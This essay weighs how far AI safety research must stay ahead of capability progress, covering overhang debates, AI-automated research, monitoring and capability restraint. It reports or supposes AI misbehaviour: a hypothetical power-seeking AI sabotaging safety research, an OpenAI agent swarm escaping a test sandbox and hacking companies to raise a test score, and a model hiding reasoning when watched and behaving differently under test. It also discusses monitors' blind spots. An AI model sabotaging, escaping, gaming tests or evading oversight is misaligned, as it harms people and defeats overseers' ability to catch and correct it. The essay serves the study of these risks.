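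*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, argued against this reasoning. It held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe should consider it obviously bad to speed up public progress towards AGI. It also argued that removing an overhang is the same as discovering a new capability sooner. For instance, a small circle of enthusiasts knew for several years that a language model does better when asked to reason step by step. Once the trick became public, companies began training models to do it, and the models improved significantly.

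Christiano replied that if a discovery makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year, AGI doesn't arrive a full year sooner, because progress also depends on slower work such as building chips, raising investment and training people. He considered it very plausible that AGI would arrive only half a year sooner. Safety researchers would then lose a year in the early period and gain half a year in the late one, so they would break even if each late year is worth two early ones.

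For example, suppose there are five early years and five late years before AGI. Counting an early year as one unit and a late year as two, safety researchers have 15 units. After the discovery they have four early years and five and a half late ones, which is also 15. If they regain r late years for each early year they lose, and a late year is worth v early ones, they come out ahead when r × v is greater than one. If they regain a quarter of a year, a late year has to be worth four early ones for them to break even.

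Christiano believed that most of the safety community's work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. With v at ten, regaining a little over a tenth of each lost year would make faster progress worthwhile. He nevertheless thought that faster progress had probably stopped being good on balance around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He argued that building GPT-3 in 2010 would have given the world more time to respond to the risk. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that faster progress in 2023 had been beneficial.

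Byrnes's hibernation argument is the case where r is zero, so most of the disagreement is about r. The little evidence about r does not favour Christiano. One participant in the discussion reported preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies that found no sign of progress slowing after a large advance. If that is generally true, the lost year is never recovered. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the technologies in it had mostly improved exponentially, so it is weak evidence about a field close to a limit.

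*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also makes the weaker argument that progress compounds, so a small push today can bring AGI much closer. A reader pointed out that this doesn't follow if progress is exponential. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% makes AGI arrive about 50 days sooner, whether the discovery comes this year or in five years. The push does more harm than that only if it changes the rate of progress, for example by attracting investors, or changes the kind of AI that people build. A reply on Conjecture's behalf made the second point, arguing that large language models were a historical accident rather than an inevitable stage, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had set the field's direction.

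The two sides also suspected different biases. Conjecture wanted a higher standard of evidence for any argument in favour of advancing capabilities, because people who find one gain money and prestige. The same reader, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that safety researchers have stronger incentives against advancing capabilities, including social pressure and discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity.

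Christiano's argument becomes weaker as AGI approaches, even if he was right about r. It depends on research being worth much more in a later period than it is now, and once that period begins, v falls towards one. A discovery then does more harm than good unless safety researchers regain all the time they lose. Amodei's change of position follows the same pattern, since he thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 but would achieve a great deal now.

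### Whether many more researchers will join in time

Safety work done now could also be worth less because other people will do it later. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, made this argument in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a forum discussion. He reasoned that if a small group could solve AI safety in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably solve it in a fraction of that time. The community is more likely to mobilise as AGI becomes visibly closer. Shulman noted that people like Bill Gates and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already considered the risk and merely thought it was too early to act.

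Yudkowsky had just argued in the same discussion that almost nobody else was doing MIRI's kind of work. He said it was hard to add much when many people were already pulling on a rope, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope". The two positions are compatible, because if thousands of people will join later, an extra researcher will make little difference then but might make a large one now. Shulman thought MIRI had reduced the risk, though by less than ten percentage points, and that even a small reduction was worth a great deal.

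Wei Dai doubted that the newcomers would help much. He thought the core of the problem was philosophical, and worried that calling it "AI control", which sounds like engineering, would lead people to overestimate how much money and staff could speed it up. Another critic doubted that newcomers would aim at the right target. This critic thought machine-learning researchers tend to try one fix after another until something seems to work, and may settle on fixes that fail on more capable systems. A more optimistic researcher expected the newcomers to solve the problems properly, and didn't know why the critic's intuitions were different.

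Part of the mobilisation has since happened. Ord recalls that about ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models to do safety work. But hundreds of specialists are still a small part of the AI community. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies increasingly do safety work that universities might once have done. Those companies have more reason than universities to concentrate on faults that customers notice.

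A late mobilisation will achieve more if more people are there to teach the newcomers. Suppose a field has 200 experienced researchers, each can train five newcomers a year, and newcomers can train others after a year. The field can grow to 7,200 people in two years. If it starts with 400, it can grow to 14,400. Expecting a mobilisation is therefore a good reason to expand the field beforehand, as Ord recommended in 2014, rather than wait.

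Early research might become more valuable for the same reason. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, compares two ways human experience might combine with AI labour shortly before AGI. If the two add up, ten units of experience and 100 units of AI work make 110, and an eleventh unit of experience raises the total by one. If AI work instead multiplies the value of experience, say by ten, the eleventh unit raises the total by ten. In the second case, people who do direct research now are also improving themselves in Ord's sense, because they learn to judge and guide research that they will later hand over. Their work can be valuable for this reason even if its results are useless.

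### What became of early safety research

Some safety research is now old enough to show how nearsighted the researchers were. In the discussion of MIRI's chances, Yudkowsky described the Institute's work on "tiling" agents as an early start on a task that was probably highly serial and time-sensitive. A tiling agent is a program that can design a successor, prove that the successor will keep the same goals, and trust the proof. At the time, many people imagined AGI as an ideal reasoner that followed explicit mathematical rules. Developers instead built neural networks whose reasoning nobody can write out as a proof. None of the main safety methods for today's models comes from the work on tiling agents, and by 2020 MIRI had judged that its research programme had largely failed.

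The question behind MIRI's mathematics has become more relevant, because AI systems now help to build their successors. But the mathematics described a kind of machine that is now dated. This is close to what Ord meant by nearsightedness, since MIRI's researchers foresaw a real problem but couldn't foresee the form it would take.

MIRI's researchers also expected it to be hard to specify human values, that is, to write a function that correctly separates good outcomes from bad ones. A critic later argued that GPT-4 was already fairly good at this, at least by human standards. If so, mainstream AI research solved much of the problem without trying to, which is another of the ways Ord thought early work could be wasted. Results on tests of everyday moral judgement fit this explanation, since they improve closely with general capability. But a model that can tell good outcomes from bad ones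 may still not act on the difference, and that part of the problem remains.

RLHF did much better. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and others used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. The method worked for language models as well as simulated figures, perhaps because it required only that people could compare two results.

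Even so, people disagree about whether the early start did any good. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that RLHF had made little difference to the usefulness of AI products, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that it was increasingly inevitable that others would develop it. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

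How much credit or blame the early RLHF research deserves depends on how soon someone else would have done it. If others would have developed RLHF within months, the early research neither protected anyone for long nor brought AGI much closer. If they would have taken years, it gave safety researchers a useful method early but left them less time before AGI. RLHF shows that people can predict five years ahead which methods will matter, but it is weaker evidence that they should have developed this one sooner.

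We can't calculate Ord's factor of a tenth from so few cases, especially when people remember them because they were prominent. The larger study of 521 contributions doesn't help, because it measured which models the research needed, not how useful the results were. The cases fit the idea that predictions get worse the further ahead they look. RLHF was widely used five years after the backflip, while the machines MIRI's theorists were thinking about in 2013 still don't exist.

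The best early investment may have been in people. Ord gives AI governance as an example of a field that was worth founding. He also says that many people who work on the biggest risks told him they were inspired by his book *The Precipice*, which he had hesitated to write because he feared AGI was too close. These examples support his 2014 advice to put growth first, but he chose them from his own career and circle, and nobody has counted the fields, books and organisations from the same years that failed.

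## When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them. If they come to do most of it, estimates of how long safety research will take could be wrong by a factor of ten, because those estimates assume people do the work.

A company that wants ten times as many researchers can run ten times as many copies of a model, if it has the computing power. The extra copies speed up work that can be split among many researchers. AI systems may also speed up work whose steps must be done in order, because they can think faster than people. If each step takes an hour rather than a week, the whole sequence finishes much sooner.

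A piece of safety research might take people 25 years, like the long pieces in Soares's example. If they would spend 20 of those years thinking and five waiting for experiments, AI systems that think 20 times as fast but can't speed up the experiments would finish it in six years. But if AI also makes capability research ten times as fast, an AGI that was 26 years away arrives in less than three. The safety research would have finished a year before AGI without AI help, but now finishes more than three years after it. So it matters which kind of research AI speeds up more, and which it speeds up first.

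### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, developers use AI systems to build more capable systems, which then help build the next ones. In the safety loop, developers use the systems they can already handle safely to get better at handling more capable ones. Carlsmith's strategy, "AI for AI safety", is to make the safety loop outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

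The safety loop includes more than alignment research. AI systems could repair security flaws, leaving fewer computers for a rogue AI to break into. They could also test new models and forecast their dangers, or help governments check compliance with an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use. Developers will soon be able to put enormous amounts of AI labour into capability research. If alignment still depends on human labour, he expects them to quickly build systems they can't control, unless they hold back for a long time.

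His plan works best in what he calls the sweet spot, a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, the sweet spot might run from 60 to 80. Developers who advance ten levels a year spend two years in it, or one if AI doubles their pace. Precautions such as better computer security might raise the upper limit to 90, adding six months at the faster pace.

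If people can hold back AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so in the sweet spot, because AI systems can then also use the extra time. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown would achieve more now than in 2023. But Carlsmith also sees a case for earlier pauses, which would give governments and companies practice at coordinating. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment.

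Carlsmith does not assume that we will benefit from a "sweet spot", where AI systems can transform safety research but cannot yet overpower people. Systems that good at research might already be able to overpower people, or developers might pass through the sweet spot in a few weeks. Beyond it is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and everyone relies on them choosing not to. In a comment, John Wentworth objected that this model leaves out the number of developers. If one company stops at capability level 65 and a rival continues to 85, the first company's caution protects nobody. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this in an earlier essay and preferred a simple model.

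### The case for human-led progress first

Some people doubt that the safety loop can get started. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They complained that people who plan to have each generation of AI align the next don't explain how alignment gets solved along the way. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Developers would probably have to stop for many years while that happened.

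One reason for this view is that people may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results, of which ten are sound. Human judges accept 90% of the sound results but mistakenly accept 10% of the rest. That leaves nine sound results and 99 unsound ones, so only one in 12 accepted results is sound. If the judges mistakenly accepted only 1% of the unsound results, nearly half of the accepted results would be sound. Capability researchers also accept bad ideas, but they usually find out when the new model performs no better than the old one.

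A power-seeking AI system might also sabotage safety research by working honestly on faster training methods but deliberately badly on methods for detecting power-seeking AI. People would then see impressive results in training and slow progress in detection, and might conclude that alignment is simply hard. A final worry is that any system able to help much with alignment could also overpower people, so its developers would need to have aligned it already.

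Carlsmith takes all three objections seriously but thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labour before anyone has made a serious effort to use it. The objections don't apply equally to all safety research. An untrustworthy system can safely write a mathematical proof, as long as a reliable program checks every step. The case for human-led progress is strongest where people have to rely on the AI system's judgement or honesty.

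### Which research speeds up first

Even if AI systems are honest and people can judge their work, their help with safety may come too late. In January 2026, Jan Wehner forecast that most areas of capability research would speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do, meaning that a field would make as much progress in one year as it would in ten with the tools of the time. He did not predict when this would happen.

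Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored them from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to speed up. These were short tasks, routine work, plentiful data, clear feedback, a need for labour rather than computing power, a low risk of sabotage by the AI, and a commercial incentive. He averaged his scores with those of three chatbots, giving his own more weight. Feedback and the need for labour counted most towards the total.

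| Area | Kind | Feedback | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capability | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Cheaper training and running of models | Capability | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Producing training data | Capability | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Further training after the main training run | Capability | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Control of models that may be hostile | Safety | 4.4 | 5.8 |
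| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Better methods for the main training run | Capability | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Supervising work that people struggle to judge | Safety | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Nearly the whole gap between the capability and safety areas comes from their feedback scores. The capability areas average 6.4 overall and the safety areas 5.2, but without feedback the averages would be 6.0 and 5.9. Safety research has an advantage in needing less computing power, because extra AI researchers can't do much for the main training run if they have to wait for processors.

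One commenter thought Wehner had underestimated how hard capability research would become to measure. When an AI system can do most tasks that take a week, a realistic test of the next system may also take a week, but many safety experiments would still take only minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for cheaper training, where the model's capability stays the same, and for the main training run, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Testing, control and interpretability would move up to third, fourth and fifth place if the feedback scores of the other three capability areas fell to the safety average. Capability research would still lead on average, by 5.8 to 5.2.

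The same commenter objected that AI systems might well not sabotage anything. Wehner had given sabotage a low weight, and leaving it out only narrows the gap from 1.2 points to 0.9. Another reader suggested that some fields can use a lot of mediocre work. Control researchers benefit from thousands of examples of an AI inserting a hidden flaw into a program, even if an expert would spot most of the flaws, while thousands of mediocre ideas for training a model are of little use. Wehner agreed that this would help with control and testing for dangerous capabilities, though it would also help with producing training data.

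The forecast took about a week to make and rests on judgements that Wehner calls highly uncertain. It is most useful for showing what would have to change. He recommends turning more safety problems into experiments with measurable results, and writing detailed research proposals so that AI systems have to generate fewer ideas. A company could also give its safety researchers access to each new model a month before its capability researchers.

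### Hastening the capabilities that help safety

Others want to change the order by improving the skills that safety research needs. Greenblatt and Stastny propose speeding up AI systems' ability to fully automate safety work, relative to when they become more dangerous. They accept that this might speed up AI in general somewhat. Wei Dai suggests making AI systems better at strategy, so that they might recognise that improving themselves is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that the same skill would help a misaligned system take over.

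A critic of such proposals argued in 2026 that much the same weaknesses in AI systems hold back both safety and capability research. The systems are unreliable when nobody can tell them the right answer, and they reason poorly about messy conceptual questions. A method that made them better at philosophy would probably also make them better at choosing experiments for the next training run. The critic thought it contradictory to believe that outsiders can easily improve these skills but that the improvement won't help companies that already spend billions on capability.

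A project that makes capability research speed up sooner may be acceptable if it brings the speedup in safety research forward by more. In one of Wehner's scenarios, capability research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and safety research does so in 2032. A project that brings the safety date forward by six months and the capability date by three reduces the gap from 24 months to 21. But everyone whose work can't be sped up in the same way, such as a diplomat negotiating a pause, has three months less to do it. If the project brings both dates forward equally, the gap stays the same and the diplomat still loses time.

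The critic also argues that models will lack trustworthiness more than skill. Models will probably become good at alignment research as they become more capable, but today's models still flatter users and depart from their developers' rules. Developers could not hand safety research over to such a model, however well it reasoned. The critic therefore prefers work that makes models more trustworthy, such as learning how to test a model that suspects it is being tested. This seems the better choice where companies already have strong reasons to develop the skill themselves. It is less clear for philosophy, because philosophical skill earns companies little money.

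### What automated research had achieved by late 2026

AI has already sped up capability research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. She points out that the faster pace leaves less time to check each new model before it helps build its successor.

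Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured progress on tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. The staff answered quickly, and making one part of each person's job 12 times faster does not make the whole company 12 times faster. METR's figure describes only capability, so safety research at Anthropic may have sped up by more or less.

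Most of the speed-up has come from AI systems assisting people rather than replacing them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

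According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic also estimated that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development during one week in July, and about 12% of the part that AI systems drove. Everything else therefore received about seven times as much AI-driven computing power as safety did. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. That is also a reason to expect automation to help such research less.

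OpenAI's figures show that this help is uneven. *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI also asked researchers whether people or agents had come up with the main ideas behind its recent Astra models. Safety researchers and those who train models further after the main training run credited people with all of them. Some of those who work on the main run had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones. The sample is small, but it supports Wehner's view that safety is behind and suggests that he may have placed the main training run too low.

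Models do better on standardised tests than in this kind of daily work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models. The best could complete half of the tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, if the answers were easy to check, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such results greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies, where the work is messier. He is right about the gap, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. But their success rate had doubled in seven months, so they were improving at this work too.

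METR also gave models work that is closer to safety research. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Both tasks require the judgement that alignment theory needs, and models may soon have it if they keep improving at that rate.

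Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

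The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of the money for the model unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

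Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Companies have since released stronger models. But the agents' mistakes would be especially harmful in alignment research, where somebody has to notice that a promising approach has failed and start again. It is encouraging that the AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts found later, although the agents could not use this criticism effectively.

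### The Riemann hypothesis and serial time

In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Other AI proofs of hard problems appeared the same autumn.

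This is strong evidence against treating serial time as fixed. Soares used pure mathematics as his model of work that more people can't speed up, and few mathematicians would have planned on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. If a plan for safe AGI had included that proof as a step, a sensible schedule would have allowed decades for it. An AI system can try many approaches at once, pursue each one faster than a person could, and discard those the checker rejects.

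Mathematicians had spent more than a century and a half developing the theory around the problem, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so we should not conclude that AI would have needed only months if it had started in 1859. There is also a selection effect, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list those they fail to solve.

The most important difference from alignment is that Riemann had stated the problem exactly. Everyone agreed on what would count as a proof, and the checker meant that nobody had to trust Claude. Goertzel doubted that anyone knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and nobody has yet done so for a whole AGI. A computer could confirm that a proof about a safe system is valid, but not that the proof's definition of "safe" is the one people need.

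Parts of safety research do resemble mathematics. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could prove large amounts of software secure, which would make it much harder for a rogue AI to break into computers. He adds that forecasting gives clear feedback, because events show who was right. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a standard problem in alignment. The agents were scored on the strong model's performance, and they beat the human baseline.

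Scoring results makes research faster, but it doesn't ensure that the research is relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they studied were strongly correlated with general capability. An AI system told to raise those scores could succeed by making models more capable, and its developers would mistake this for rapid progress on safety. Before people give an AI system a safety problem and a score to improve, they need good evidence that a higher score means a safer model. AI systems are still weak at finding that evidence.

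Wehner's scores for feedback average 3.4 in the safety areas and 7.5 in the capability areas. If these scores are roughly right, the sharp drop in serial time that mathematicians have just seen will reach most capability research before most safety research, and will reach alignment theory last. The safety research that would otherwise take 25 years may take much less, but the time until AGI would probably shrink even more.

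### Safety work to leave to AI systems, and work to finish first

People can leave work to AI systems when the results are easy to check. This includes proofs of statements that everyone accepts, secure software, searches for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and large sets of routine experiments. It also includes making known safeguards cheaper to run, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. A researcher who plans to spend the next five years on one of these problems may find that an AI system solves it in a week. The exception is work that people need before they can safely use AI researchers.

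Monitoring is the clearest example. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, of which people saw about 50. If the monitors miss the kinds of sabotage the agents are inclined to attempt, human reviewers won't see it either. Researchers have to find these blind spots before the agents do most of the safety research, because after that they would rely on the agents to report them.

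People also need to be able to judge research they did not do. In the example with 1,000 results, cutting the judges' error rate from 10% to 1% raised the share of accepted results that were sound from one in 12 to nearly half. Producing ten times as many results would not have changed that share. Researchers can prepare by planting known errors in safety papers and measuring how many the judges catch. They can also write down in advance what would show that an alignment method has failed. AI systems can help with both, but people have to supply the first trusted examples.

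The urgency of alignment theory depends on whether people must make the main discoveries themselves. If Leahy and colleagues are right that they must, research by AI systems makes this work more urgent because it shortens the time people have. If Carlsmith is right, people need only understand the problem well enough to recognise a good solution. That takes less work, but it is still a reason to do theory now, because people can't learn to judge solutions in the months that developers may spend in the sweet spot.

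Companies also have to decide how to use the sweet spot before it begins. They can decide now what share of their AI labour will go to safety and which warning signs would make them stop. Once AI systems are doing most of the research, a company will lose far more progress than it would today for each week it spends negotiating such rules, and its managers will be less willing to wait.

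## The argument that safety must stay ahead of capability

A company that makes rules in advance has to decide what would make it stop. Carlsmith's condition is that a developer's capability frontier must never pass its safety range. The frontier is the highest level of capability the developer has reached so far, and the safety range is the highest level it can handle safely.

We can reconstruct the argument for this condition from four premises:

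1. At any given time, a developer can safely handle AI systems only up to some level of capability.
2. Systems far enough above that level could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, such as human extinction.
3. Raising the safety range takes time, and it may not rise as fast as capability does.
4. A developer should not run a serious risk of such a catastrophe if waiting would avoid it.

On this argument, developers should keep their most capable systems within the range that safety methods can handle at every stage, and wait whenever the next system would fall outside it.

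Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safety must stay ahead of capability even if AI systems do all the alignment research, because they need time too. He complains that many objections do not address the scenarios in which humanity survives only if AI development slows down. In his view, someone who finds those scenarios realistic and still opposes any slowdown is in effect accepting that humanity will not survive them.

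Critics who address those scenarios mainly reply that errors may show up while they are still small, that nobody can say where the safety range ends, and that one developer may achieve nothing by waiting if its rivals carry on.

### Why keeping pace may not be enough

Suppose models are at capability level 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while safety methods are adequate only up to level 40. Developers have already violated Carlsmith's condition, but they can still repair the damage because failures become irreversible only at level 80. Each year, capability rises by 10 levels and the safety range by 15.

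| | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability frontier | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Safety range | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 |

Safety improves faster than capability throughout and catches up after four years. But capability reaches level 80 after two years, when safety methods are adequate only up to level 70, because safety research started too far behind. Developers could wait eight months at that point for the methods to reach level 80. They could also slow capability to 7.5 levels a year from the start, or speed up safety to 20.

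The example depends on the difference between failures people can repair and failures they can't. The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, as OpenAI revealed in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was minimal, so OpenAI could study what had gone wrong and try again. If a far more capable group of agents had taken control of the computers people would need to stop it, OpenAI might not have been able to try again.

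Tests may not reveal such a failure in advance. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra in which the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1%, and if it recognises all of them, they will measure zero. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Even if a model never noticed a test, the evidence would be incomplete, because nobody can give it a real opportunity to seize power just to see what it does.

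Safety research also needs a lead because a finding protects nobody until developers build it into the systems they run. If that takes six months and capability rises by 10 levels a year, the research must be five levels ahead of the frontier for the safeguards in use to match it. If AI systems triple the pace of capability research, a six-month delay requires a lead of 15 levels. If a developer could be overestimating its safety range by five levels, it needs to add five levels to that lead.

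### Finding errors while they are small

Many developers think engineers learn what is safe by building systems, watching them fail and correcting them. On this view, a rule that safety must come first prevents engineers from learning what they need to know to make systems safe. The July break-in supports this view in one respect, since it gave researchers a real fault to study. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that companies might have to pace AI development so society could prepare.

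Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommended that companies instead develop their safety practices the way they develop products, starting with a rough version and improving it. His main example was the if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Early commitments were vague and poorly justified, but Karnofsky thought critics should pay more attention to how often companies revised them and whether they resolved the open questions.

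Holding systems back can make later progress more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, explains that chips would keep improving during a pause in training. Suppose they become twice as powerful for the same price during a two-year pause. Without the pause, companies that released a model every six months would have gained that improvement in four steps of about 19% each. After the pause, they would get the whole improvement at once, with no intermediate systems in which to find faults. Even the debaters who had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause did not defend that kind of pause.

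This argument for small steps is convincing only while the steps stay small. At 10 levels a year, a company that releases a model every six months advances five levels at a time. If AI systems triple the pace, each release is 15 levels above the last, and a fault that nobody could see in one model could become irreversible within two releases. People who want to learn from small errors would then have a reason to support a limit on speed, even if they don't accept that safety must be ahead. The danger of a sudden jump counts mostly against short pauses that end abruptly, since governments could let companies use the better chips gradually.

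### Where the safety range ends

A commenter on one of Carlsmith's earlier essays found the concept of a safety range dubious because it could mean several things. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best knowledge anyone has, which the commenter thought no company of more than about ten people would ever do in a new field. It could also mean the most capable system the company could deploy safely given how well its staff actually work together. If the limit is level 75 for the ideal company and level 60 for the real one, a company at level 70 can claim to meet Carlsmith's condition while breaking it in practice.

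The commenter also pointed out that safety depends on much more than capability and doubted that most work affects only the frontier or only the safety range. Carlsmith accepted that what a developer can do safely may differ from what it will do, but still found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that our ability to make AI safe has to keep up.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier precisely. A company can thus believe it has a comfortable lead when it has none. This uncertainty would normally justify a larger margin, but a margin wide enough to cover complete ignorance would rule out every new system, including the harmless ones. Critics can fairly ask what evidence would ever allow a developer to continue.

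One answer is to limit something measurable instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting companies advance according to how risky their systems are. The forecasting group thinks such rules would be ideal if governments applied them well. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety. But judgements of risk are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more harm with these rules than with simpler ones.

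In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a member of the group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count processors more easily than judge whether a model is honest. But a company can stay under the cap and still build something it can't handle, for example after discovering a much more efficient algorithm. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak also believes that safety requires a cap on the rate of progress, but does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

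### Two ways to gain a lead

Differential development means putting more effort into technologies that reduce a danger, so that they arrive before the technologies that create it. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied this idea to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted researchers to improve safety relative to general capability, and drew up a form with questions that included how a project might speed up general capabilities. Later research found that about half of common safety tests largely measure capability, which shows how easily researchers could answer that question incorrectly.

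A researcher or a donor can practise differential development without anyone else's agreement, and without anyone giving up a useful product. But it can't speed up safety research that has to be done one step at a time. And a safety method that makes models more useful may attract investment, which raises the capability frontier as well as the safety range.

Amodei hopes to improve the whole industry's safety work through competition. He tells recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field by being ahead. Zvi objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence,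 and thinks that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei's method can spread existing practices, but that doesn't solve a shortage of good ones.

Capability restraint means holding back frontier AI development to give safety research more time. Carlsmith distinguishes several forms. A company that is ahead can "burn its lead" by slowing down until its rivals have almost caught up, so a four-month lead gains it at most four months. A company can also drop out of the race and continue with safety research alone, though the others will still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. In collective restraint, several developers slow down together because of an agreement or a law.

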